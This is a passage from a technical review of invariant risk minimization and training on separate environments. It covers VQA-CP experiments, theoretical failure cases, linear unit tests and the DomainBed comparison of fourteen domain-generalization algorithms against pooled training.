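Teney and colleagues started from the idea behind IRM but could not get IRMv1 to work on any practical task. In their own method, all environments share a representation $\Phi$, but each environment $e$ has its own classifier $W_e$. A penalty on the variance of the weights pulls the $E$ classifiers together:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,W_1,\dots,W_E}\; \sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(W_e \circ \Phi) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(W_1,\dots,W_E).$$

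A new question at test time belongs to no environment, so the network uses the average of the classifiers' weights. By the end of training, the weights are so similar that using the median instead makes no real difference.

In Colored MNIST, only colour adds to the penalty, because only its weight differs between environments. Let colour and digit each be +1 or −1. A logistic classifier for the first environment, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, gives colour a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. In the second environment, where they agree 90% of the time, the weight is 2.20. Both classifiers give the digit a weight of 1.10.

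But the network can remove that difference in two ways. Its shared layers can stop passing on colour, or its classifiers can settle on a common colour weight near 1.73, the value the pooled data would give. The compromise raises the training loss less. A pooled network always incurs no penalty, because identical classifiers have no variance, and if $\lambda$ is very large the method turns into pooled training. IRMv1 avoids this problem because it penalises the compromise too. Teney and colleagues concede that their version lacks some of IRM's guarantees, though they found it stable to train. Only experiments can show whether it beats pooling, and if it does, the reason is probably how training proceeds at moderate values of $\lambda$.

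The network can also lower the variance penalty by shrinking the classifiers' weights and enlarging the features, a rescaling loophole like the one Arjovsky and colleagues had to close. Measuring the variance relative to the size of the weights removes this incentive, and it gave slightly better results.

### Question types as environments

Each question in the VQA data has one of 65 type labels. Teney and colleagues randomly assigned these types to environments of equal size, splitting a type where necessary. Accuracy was highest with 15 environments. It declined with more, which they attributed to too little data and variety in each environment.

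This partition puts most of the "What sport" questions into one environment. Answering "tennis" based on those words helps that environment's classifier but not the other fourteen, so their weights for this rule should differ. A racket in the photograph can point to tennis in several types of question, so the weights for it can agree across environments. This difference is presumably why the partition helps. The shortcuts are more like the arrows and handwriting in the two chess books than the colours in Colored MNIST, because each shortcut exists mainly in one environment.

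A second partition did not use the type labels. It represented each question by the set of words it contained, grouped the questions into clusters with a standard algorithm (k-means), and divided the clusters among environments.

The table shows accuracy for networks trained and tested only on "other" questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number. The validation set is 8,000 questions held out at random from the training data, so it follows the same distribution.

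| Training | Validation | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 54.74% | 43.33% |
| Random environments | 53.34% | 43.51% |
| Environments from clustered questions | 54.10% | 46.35% |
| Environments from question types | 53.87% | 47.60% |
| Question types, best training schedule | 53.98% | 48.06% |
| No variance penalty | 40.76% | 39.14% |

The random partition is the decisive control because it keeps the same separate classifiers, penalty and final averaging. Any of these might have improved the network regardless of what was in the environments, since averaging several classifiers often helps, and so do many penalties on weights. But with random environments, test accuracy was practically the same as with pooling, so the gain of about four points must come from how the questions were sorted. The causal view also predicts no gain from random environments, since random subsets of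 a pool contain nothing unstable for the method to detect.

Without the variance penalty, accuracy fell below the pooled baseline on both sets. Averaging separate classifiers evidently doesn't produce a good one when nothing keeps them similar. The "best training schedule" alternated between updating different parts of the network after four passes of ordinary training. It was the best of four such schedules, whose results ranged from 47.38% to 48.06%, so the extra half point may well be chance.

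Pooled training has the highest validation score, so an engineer with no access to the test distribution would have had no reason to give up pooling. The validation scores also rank the clustered questions above the question types, while the test scores rank them in the opposite order.

### A test that matches the partition

Teney and colleagues split the data by question type because they believed that a good model shouldn't depend too much on the general form of a question. But VQA-CP was built so that the distribution of answers for each question type differs between training and test, so the best partition used the same attribute that defines the shift. Teney and colleagues admit that this partly defeats the purpose of the benchmark, and say they added the clustering experiment to show a more general use. The clusters still have this problem to some extent, because accuracy was higher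 the more closely they matched the true question types.

They also report that clustering the data by the answers, by image features, or by combinations of these with the question words improved neither validation nor test accuracy. The researchers therefore had to know, or guess well, which correlation would break, because the method did not identify it.

They say this themselves, and regard the partition as a way to give the network knowledge that the pooled examples don't contain. Suppose one dataset's annotators wrote mostly short questions with the answer "yes", and another's wrote mostly long ones with the answer "no". Someone who suspects that length is a bad guide can build environments in which its link with the answer varies. This is a reasonable way to use expertise, but the claim that the partition adds knowledge is weaker than the claim that shuffling hides something the network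 would otherwise have found.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes other weaknesses of VQA-CP. Most published methods rely on knowing that the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. Most also use the test set to choose settings, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. Researchers usually measure ordinary accuracy on a second copy of the network, retrained on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and the damage to accuracy doesn't show.

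To demonstrate the first problem, they wrote a program that identifies the question type and ignores the photograph and the rest of the question. It then guesses at random, preferring answers that were rare in training. The table compares it with networks trained on all kinds of questions. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) train a second model to answer from the bias alone, so that the main network learns mainly from the questions the second model gets wrong.

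| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 37.9% | 41.6% | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Environments from question types | 42.4% | 47.7% | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Clark and colleagues | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |

Clark and colleagues' method scored almost ten points higher overall than training on separate environments, but its lead comes entirely from yes/no and number questions, on which the random guesses scored higher than every method. On the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, the two methods score about the same. The overall score for separate environments had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, compared with 0.2 for the baseline.

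When Teney and colleagues retrained on VQA v2, their method and the baseline both scored 61.1%, while the method of Clark and colleagues scored 56.4%. Training with separate environments thus seems to reduce accuracy little under ordinary conditions. In the breakdown by question type, though, Teney and colleagues' method scored below the baseline on yes/no, number and other questions. These figures can't all come from the same runs as the overall scores, because the overall score is an average across the three types and would have fallen too.

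More than half of the method's best gain disappears when it is compared with a stronger baseline. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports that a pooled network of the same general design scored 45.96% on the "other" questions, compared with 43.33% for the baseline in the environment experiments. The 45.96% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the training epoch with the highest test accuracy. But the stronger baseline also did better on held-out training questions, at 59% against 55%, so the choice of epoch is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Nobody seems to have checked whether separate environments would improve the stronger network by as much.

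The same work includes a simple alternative that needs no environments. It shows the network each question again with a photograph from another question, and penalises a high score for the original answer, which the new photograph doesn't support. With the best penalty weight, this reached 47.95%, almost the same as the 48.06% from splitting by question type. This figure also benefits from tuning on the test set, and the method also requires knowing in advance that the questions are the source of the problem.

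Even a genuine gain on VQA-CP would be weak evidence that a method handles other shortcuts. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine OOD test sets from VQA v2, each for a different kind of shortcut. One covers keywords, such as "banana" prompting the answer "yellow", and another covers objects in the photograph. For each shortcut, they grouped the test questions by the relevant keyword or object, selected the groups dominated by a few answers, and kept the questions with rare answers. Clark and colleagues' method outperformed its underlying network on only a few of the nine test sets. Using question types as environments could easily have the same limitation, because splitting by question type isn't designed to vary the link between a visible object and the answer.

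### Reworded questions

Two further experiments by Teney and colleagues avoid the circularity of VQA-CP because their tests were not designed around the partition. The first used GQA, a dataset whose questions are generated from templates. In its balanced version, about 17% of the training questions come with up to three equivalent forms, such as "Is there a fence in the scene?" and "Do you see a fence?". Teney and colleagues built four environments, each with one form of every question. The photographs and answers are the same in all four and only the wording changes, which is close to a textbook intervention.

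| Training | 6,000 examples | 188,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, original questions | 28.42% | 43.99% |
| Pooled, with the equivalent forms added | 27.69% | 43.85% |
| Four environments | 32.91% | 45.01% |

Pooling the extra forms slightly reduced accuracy, while keeping them separate raised it, although both networks saw the same questions in every batch. This is the work's most direct comparison of pooling and separation. Teney and colleagues attribute the drop to pooling, which made the mix of training questions less like the test's. They report no control with random environments for this experiment, so some of the gain may come from having four classifiers.

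The advantage shrinks from 4.5 points to one as the data grow, and on the full training set it is no longer visible. Presumably a large enough set contains so many ways of asking a question that the network can learn which differences in wording are irrelevant without the help of environments. At 188,000 examples, accuracy rose on eight of ten categories of question but fell by three to four points on the other two. The experiment is evidence that environments can make up for a shortage of examples, but it doesn't test robustness to a new distribution, because the test data resemble the training data.

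### Two datasets with recorded origins

The environments in the second experiment were two separately collected datasets, VQA v2 and Visual Genome. This setup comes closest to the ordinary case of an engineer deciding whether to merge several sources, and it produced the smallest gain. On the VQA v2 validation set, a network trained on the merged data scored 63.32% (standard deviation 0.35 over several runs), and one trained with the two sources as separate environments scored 63.80% (standard deviation 0.17). Averaging the predictions of four networks reduced the difference to about a quarter of a percentage point (65.47% against 65.73%).

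On Visual Genome's own validation questions, the merged data did better instead, scoring 61.20% against 60.54% for separate environments. Teney and colleagues call the improvement on VQA v2 very small but say it requires nothing extra. Given the loss on Visual Genome, these results don't seem to make a case against merging. Having only two environments also gives the penalty little information.

Another attempt used an existing division in GQA, which has a balanced training set and a larger unbalanced one. Treating these as two environments lowered accuracy on the balanced validation set.

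### A related test with other methods

No other group seems to have run a direct replication. The closest test is in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, who had worked with Teney on the criticism of VQA-CP. They partitioned GQA in four different ways and trained networks on each partition with IRMv1 and with Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss. They tested on GQA-OOD, which divides the questions into a "head" with common answers and a "tail" with rare ones. The table gives the mean of the head and tail accuracies. A network with ordinary training scored 44.8%.

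| Partition | Number of groups | IRMv1 | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or tail | 2 | 47.2% | 46.9% |
| General kind of answer, such as colours | 115 | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Exact answer | 1,833 | 35.8% | 28.6% |
| Kind of answer and object, such as colours of bags | 133,328 | 33.8% | 19.4% |

As with VQA-CP, the partition that helped was the one that the test itself uses, and all the others did harm. Very small groups are part of the problem, as Teney and colleagues also found when they used too many environments. The comparison is rough, because Shrestha and colleagues ran each configuration only once and chose the settings by training on a tenth of the data. It also puts IRM at a disadvantage, because they used the answer itself in defining the groups. If every question in an environment has the same answer, the best classifier for that environment can ignore both the question and the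 photograph. Still, the penalty on large output scores that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed against gradient starvation reached 46.9% in the same test, without any partition.

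## When does learning across environments fail in theory?

IRMv1's poor results on most partitions of GQA could be due to the partitions, the penalty, or the idea behind the penalty. Theory can help separate these explanations, because in a mathematical model the right answer is known and the data can be unlimited.

### IRM's own guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear data, invariance in training can carry over to new environments. In their theorem the input is a linear mixture of stable features, which determine the label up to independent noise, and spurious features, which may correlate with that noise. Let $d$ be the dimension of the input and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. If a linear predictor is invariant across more than

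$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and these differ enough, then it is invariant across all environments.

Each environment is meant to add an equation that an invariant predictor must satisfy, until only predictors based on stable features satisfy them all. But if 10 of 100 dimensions are stable, a representation that keeps exactly those 10 needs more than 100 environments. Each environment must also add something the others don't contain, which rules out random subsets of one dataset. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can produce differences, but it may also destroy the stable relation.

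Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem "pessimistic" because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to prove a similar theorem for non-linear representations but could not.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, pointed out that the theorem doesn't connect the rank $r$ to what IRM actually selects, and leaves open what happens with fewer environments. They studied a model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and produces both kinds of features:

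$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

Given the label, the stable features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment. The network receives only $x$, from which it could in principle recover both sets of features. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from small samples.

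If $f$ is linear and $E > d_e$, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features, except in degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint exactly and has a lower training risk. IRM therefore selects the wrong predictor even with perfect optimisation.

Suppose cow pictures tend to contain grass and fences and camel pictures tend not to. In one country the mean amounts for cows are 3 for grass and 1 for fences, in another they are 1 and 3, and for camels the signs are reversed. Every feature has variance 1. Each feature's usefulness changes between countries, but the sum of the two has mean 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both, with variance 2. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, so the sum passes IRM's test. This classifier correctly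 identifies 99.8% of the animals. If the animal's shape is a stable feature with mean 1 or −1 and variance 1, a classifier using shape alone identifies only 84%. In a third country, where grass and fences are associated with camels to the same degree, the classifier using the sum misidentifies 99.8% of the animals.

With only two environments and two spurious features, nothing in the data reveals the problem. A third training environment in which both means are 1 would reveal it, because the best weight on the sum in that environment would be 2 instead of 4. Colored MNIST was an easy case in this respect because it had two environments and only one spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic image data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

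### A predictor that only looks invariant

For non-linear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM penalty and still fails on shifted data. The construction uses a fact about high dimensions. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, nearly all examples lie at a distance of about 10 from the mean for their environment and label. It goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball around each of these means, large enough to contain almost all the training examples.
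2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the stable features.
3. Outside them, let it output all features, and use the classifier that ERM would learn.

On the training data this predictor is nearly identical to the right one. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right),$$

where the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$. For 100 spurious features and a radius of about 14, that is fewer than four examples in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of this share. On the few examples outside the balls the predictor has a lower risk than the invariant one, so the objective can even favour it.

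Suppose a new environment's means lie well outside all the balls. Nearly all its examples then do too, and the predictor classifies them as ERM would. If the link between spurious features and label is reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error exceeds about 97%. The same argument applies to V-REx and similar penalties. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, this failure would not arise, but ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

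The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. A rule that first checks whether a picture resembles a known environment seems complicated, and networks tend to learn simple rules first. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction depends on environments that overlap so little that the representation can memorise them.

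### A gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that doesn't require many dimensions or distant environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, each +1 or −1 like the label. In their example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, so the digit, which is the stable feature, is also the better predictor in training.

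Let the predictor output $a$ when both bits are +1 and $b$ when the digit is +1 and the colour −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. For squared error, and an environment where colour disagrees with the label in a share $\beta$ of the examples, the predictor passes IRMv1's rescaling check if

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1).$$

Only $a=b=0.8$, which ignores colour, and $a=b=0$ satisfy full IRM. Both also pass the rescaling check, but so do $a=0.96$, $b=0.29$ and $a=0.29$, $b=0.96$. The table gives half the mean squared error, including for a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

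| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Of the solutions that pass its test, IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss, and this solution depends on colour even more than ERM's does. It passes because two errors cancel. When the bits agree, it predicts 0.96, although the expected label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When they disagree, it predicts 0.29, although the expected label is 0.38 or 0.50. The first prediction is too high and the second is too low, so rescaling all outputs together would not reduce the loss. Full IRM would reject this solution because the expected label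 for a given output differs between environments.

Additional environments don't remove the false solution. Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them. More environments can only change which solution has the lowest average loss, and the right one has the lowest only if the average $\beta$ is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing the penalty doesn't help either, because it moves the solution steadily from ERM's towards the false one.

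All the predictors in the table except zero still follow the digit and classify 90% of the test examples correctly, so the failure affects their confidence. It was also milder when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the matching version of Colored MNIST. Across 100 randomly chosen settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The failure became clearer in a network that processed colour and greyscale separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

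Learning across environments can also fail when samples are small. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point to mimic sampling noise. The only predictor that still passed the rescaling check exactly was the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty can tolerate such noise, so the size of the penalty has to suit the amount of data.

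### The best invariant predictor in training

Even full IRM can select the wrong predictor when there are several invariant ones. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the expected label is 0.3 times either feature taken alone, in every environment. Using both together is not invariant, so IRM has to choose one. The features could be two medical tests that mean the same thing at every hospital but are sometimes inconclusive. The first is always inconclusive for a third of patients, and the second for a share of $\frac13 + 2\theta$, which depends on the hospital. Their losses are

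$$0.47 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative at every training hospital, IRM selects the second test. At a new hospital with $\theta = 0.3$, that test is inconclusive for 93% of patients, and its loss is 0.497, compared with 0.47 for the first test. The difference is small, but it shows that a stable relation to the label doesn't guarantee a stable loss. Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same everywhere would select the first test, but no features can meet this requirement if the label is more common in some places than in others.

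Kamath and colleagues also asked when an invariance found in training extends to unseen environments. Suppose the environments vary with a single number, such as $\theta$. If the distributions change continuously with $\theta$, even infinitely many training environments from part of its range may not be enough, because the distributions can change differently outside that part. If the dependence is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it, the behaviour in one part of the range determines the behaviour everywhere. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs, full IRM can identify what is invariant from almost any two environments. Nobody knows whether the differences between hospitals or countries meet the analytic condition.

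### Six unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, turned the theoretical difficulties into small problems on which anyone can try a new method. Three of IRM's four inventors took part. There are three basic problems:

- Example 1 is a regression in which the inputs include causes and effects of the label.
- Example 2 imitates cows and camels. The animal features determine the label but are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so using them takes very large weights.
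- Example 3 has a stable boundary with a small margin, while spurious features separate the classes by a much larger margin that differs between environments.

In three further versions, marked "s", a random rotation mixes the features, so a method can't just select the right columns. The default setup had five stable features, five spurious ones and three environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time Aubin and colleagues shuffled the spurious features across examples. The table gives test errors averaged over the three environments. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and the oracle is ERM trained on data in which the spurious features are already shuffled.

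| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Example 1s (squared error) | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Example 2 | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Example 3s | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

IRMv1 and the AND-mask came close to the oracle only on the regression problems. On the others, most results were little better than guessing, although every problem is linear and has only ten features. This may be partly because Aubin and colleagues chose the settings using validation data with the same spurious correlations as the training data, which favors settings that exploit them.

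The effect of adding environments differed by problem. On Example 3, IRMv1 and the AND-mask approached the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features, as the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues predicts. IRMv1 did equally well on the rotated version, but the AND-mask failed there because it compares gradients one parameter at a time. On Example 2, ERM still did better than both methods with up to ten environments.

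### When should IRM win?

The case for IRM is stronger when spurious features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared how many examples ERM and IRM need and found that the result depends on how the data are generated.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change between environments but the expected label for a given input does not. ERM and IRM then approach the same correct solution, and for large model classes they need about the same number of examples. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, with losses of at most $L$, a tolerated excess risk $\nu$ and a failure probability $\delta$, ERM needs about

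$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. IRM's bound has a 4 in place of the 2, which hardly matters if $|\mathcal{H}|$ is large. This tie assumes that the class contains the right predictor and that every environment includes every kind of input, which isn't true of a collection without cows on beaches.

ERM remains biased even with unlimited data if the input contains effects of the label, or if a hidden factor influences both the label and a spurious feature. Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM gets within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right weights with on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, so halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. They corrected an error that other researchers found in the first proof, and the main conclusion stayed the same. The guarantee requires sufficiently diverse environments. If there are $n$ input dimensions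 and the label depends on the stable features through a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments must grow roughly like $n^p$. For 100 inputs and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST, and the results matched it. ERM and IRM did about equally well when the link between colour and label came only from selecting which pictures to include, which is a covariate shift. IRM had lower test errors on the original version, where the label influences the colour, and on one that combined this with a hidden common cause. With the hidden cause alone, IRM's error was 45%, well below ERM's 70% but only slightly below the 50% that guessing would give.

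### Stable features that are hard to find

In the failures described so far, the data or the penalty does not single out the right predictor. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that even when the data do single it out, finding it may take too much computation. In their construction, one hidden combination of a few inputs predicts the label, and another input is spurious because its link with the label varies between environments. Two environments are enough to expose it. An exhaustive search over possible combinations finds the right one from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the search takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time method that succeeded on all such data would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard.

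Zhou and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to a relative of the *planted clique* problem. In a network of $m$ points where a coin toss decides each link, someone secretly connects all members of a small group to one another. The task is to find the group, and nobody knows a fast method when it is much smaller than $\sqrt{m}$. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption follows from the hardness of that problem, and their result concerns the worst case. The environments also contribute little to the difficulty, because the spurious input is easy to spot and the predictive combination of the others would be just as hard to find in a pooled dataset. The result is therefore a limit on finding stable features by any method and gives no advantage to pooling.

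Their measure of diversity is more useful in practice. In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between two environments in the mean of any spurious feature, once the stable features are fixed. If $k$ of $d$ dimensions are stable and the environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

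Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the data required, and if there are no differences, no amount of data is enough. The formula assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction. $\gamma$ can be large even if only one feature varies, and varying all $d-k$ directions takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same number as in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

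In simulations with 20 features and four environments, increasing the diversity of the environments, $\gamma$, from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples raised it from 70% to 100%. But on Colored MNIST, diversity helped pooled training (ERM) about as much as it helped IRM. As $\gamma$ increased from 0 to 0.8, worst-group accuracy rose from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM. IRM's lead was almost as large when the environments did not differ, so most of that lead can't come from comparing them.

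### Failures of the principle and of the algorithm

A failure comes from the algorithm if full IRM would find the right predictor with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The two-bit example is a failure of this kind, because IRMv1 allows a false solution that full IRM rejects. With too few environments, the principle itself fails. The sum of grass and fences has the same relation to the label in both training countries, so no method that requires only this kind of stability can reject it. The choice between two medical tests is also a failure of the principle, since both tests are invariant and the training data favour the wrong one.

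A method can do better by making stronger assumptions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, used the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but replaced the IRM objective with a direct calculation. They compare the covariance matrices of one class's examples in two environments. Stable features contribute equally to both matrices, so the directions in which the matrices don't differ are the stable ones. Training an ordinary classifier on those directions gives the right classifier. Two environments are enough for any number of spurious features, provided the variance of those features differs between the environments. A version that compares class means needs $d_e+1$ environments, as IRM does, but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. On the classification unit tests, these methods matched the oracle when their conditions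 held. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) reduces the number of environments needed by the means version to about $d_e/k+1$ when there are $k$ classes. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives a method that works with a logarithmic number of environments under other assumptions about the spurious features.

These results show that a large number of environments isn't always necessary. But the calculation by Wang and colleagues assumes that, for each label, the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, and that all spurious features within an environment have the same variance. The first assumption gives it the same weakness as matching features separately for each label. The researcher also has to specify the number of stable dimensions.

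Better algorithms of this kind don't remove the non-linear problem. A sufficiently flexible network can behave one way on inputs like those in training and another way elsewhere, and no penalty computed only on the training examples depends on what the network does elsewhere. ERM has the same weakness. Whether networks trained by gradient descent learn to behave this way has to be tested experimentally.

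## Does training on separate environments beat pooled training on realistic benchmarks?

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for training on several environments and predicting in a new one. Their scores were hard to compare because each group used its own networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran fourteen algorithms under the same conditions. Both had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to bias the comparison against it.

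### Fourteen algorithms on seven datasets

The DomainBed test software includes ERM and thirteen alternatives, among them IRM, V-REx, Group DRO, CORAL and adversarial training. Two of its seven image datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. The environments in Rotated MNIST differ in the angle of the digits. In the other five datasets, the environments are styles of picture (photographs, cartoons, sketches), separately collected sets of photographs, or the locations of four camera traps that photograph wild animals.

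Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and test environment. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, for a total of 58,000 trained networks. For the photographs and drawings, they started from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

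Someone then has to choose among the 20 runs. This step, *model selection*, is awkward because nobody is supposed to see the test environment beforehand. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the run with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains each choice of settings several times, leaving out a different training environment each time, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the environments left out.
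- *Test-domain validation* picks the run with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment. This is cheating, and they report it only as a reference. They limited it to one look per choice of settings, at the end of training.

The table gives accuracy averaged over all seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
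| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, and that no improvement was statistically significant. The first claim doesn't quite match their results, since CORAL led by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. The second depends on only three repetitions, which are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. On Office-Home, a dataset of 65 classes in four picture styles, CORAL was at least two points ahead under every rule, and the standard error of each score was only 0.3 points under training-domain validation. CORAL may therefore have a small real advantage on some data. Gulrajani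 and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM or CORAL.

IRM's average is lower than ERM's mainly because of DomainNet, the largest dataset, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other six datasets, their averages differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. Rotated MNIST doesn't help distinguish the algorithms, because they all scored about 98% on it.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On the five datasets other than the two versions of MNIST, ERM averaged 58.0% with a ResNet-18 and 63.3% with the larger ResNet-50. A carefully tuned ERM also beat the best published scores on four datasets, averaging 81.9% against 81.6%, but some of the published scores came from the smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result doesn't refute the earlier work, because stronger implementations of the rival methods might still do better than ERM.

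### Why the selection rule can cancel the penalty

On Colored MNIST, ERM and IRM looked almost equally bad under the usual rule. The next table shows their accuracy when they were tested on the environment where the link between colour and label is reversed.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 23.1% | 58.5% |
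| V-REx | 10.2% | 10.1% | 55.2% |

A score of 10% means that the network followed colour on practically every image. The same random search produced the IRM networks that scored 10.2% and those that scored 58.5%. The latter relied much less on colour, but training-domain validation didn't pick them. The held-back examples have the same link between colour and label as the training examples, so colour still predicts the label better than the digit does. IRM's penalty works by giving up that extra accuracy, so choosing the run with the highest accuracy on the held-back examples means choosing one in which the penalty was too weak to have any effect.

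Leave-one-domain-out validation seems better suited to the problem because it measures accuracy in an environment the network hasn't seen. But Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so leaving one out means IRM has no second environment to compare with the first. Colour also predicts the label well in both, so a network that learns to rely on colour in one does well in the other. IRM's 23.1% accuracy has a standard error of almost 11 points, which suggests that the three repetitions gave very different results.

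The rule can also lower accuracy where there was no problem before. When the test environment was the one with 90% agreement between colour and label, the two training environments linked colour to label in opposite directions. A network that learned colour in one did badly in the other, so the networks with the best average had probably learned almost nothing. ERM's test accuracy under this rule was 50.0%, the same as guessing, compared with 71.7% under training-domain validation.

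Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete. Like the method itself, each selection rule depends on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Training-domain validation assumes that the two are similar, and leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the new environment comes from the same population of environments as the old ones. An engineer who expects a shortcut to reverse in the new environment can't rely on either rule.

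Poor model selection doesn't explain all of IRM's results, however. When runs were selected using data from the test environment, IRM beat pooled training (ERM) by ten points on Colored MNIST, a dataset IRM's inventors designed, averaged over its three test environments. It did worse than ERM on all six other datasets, including by 13 points on DomainNet.

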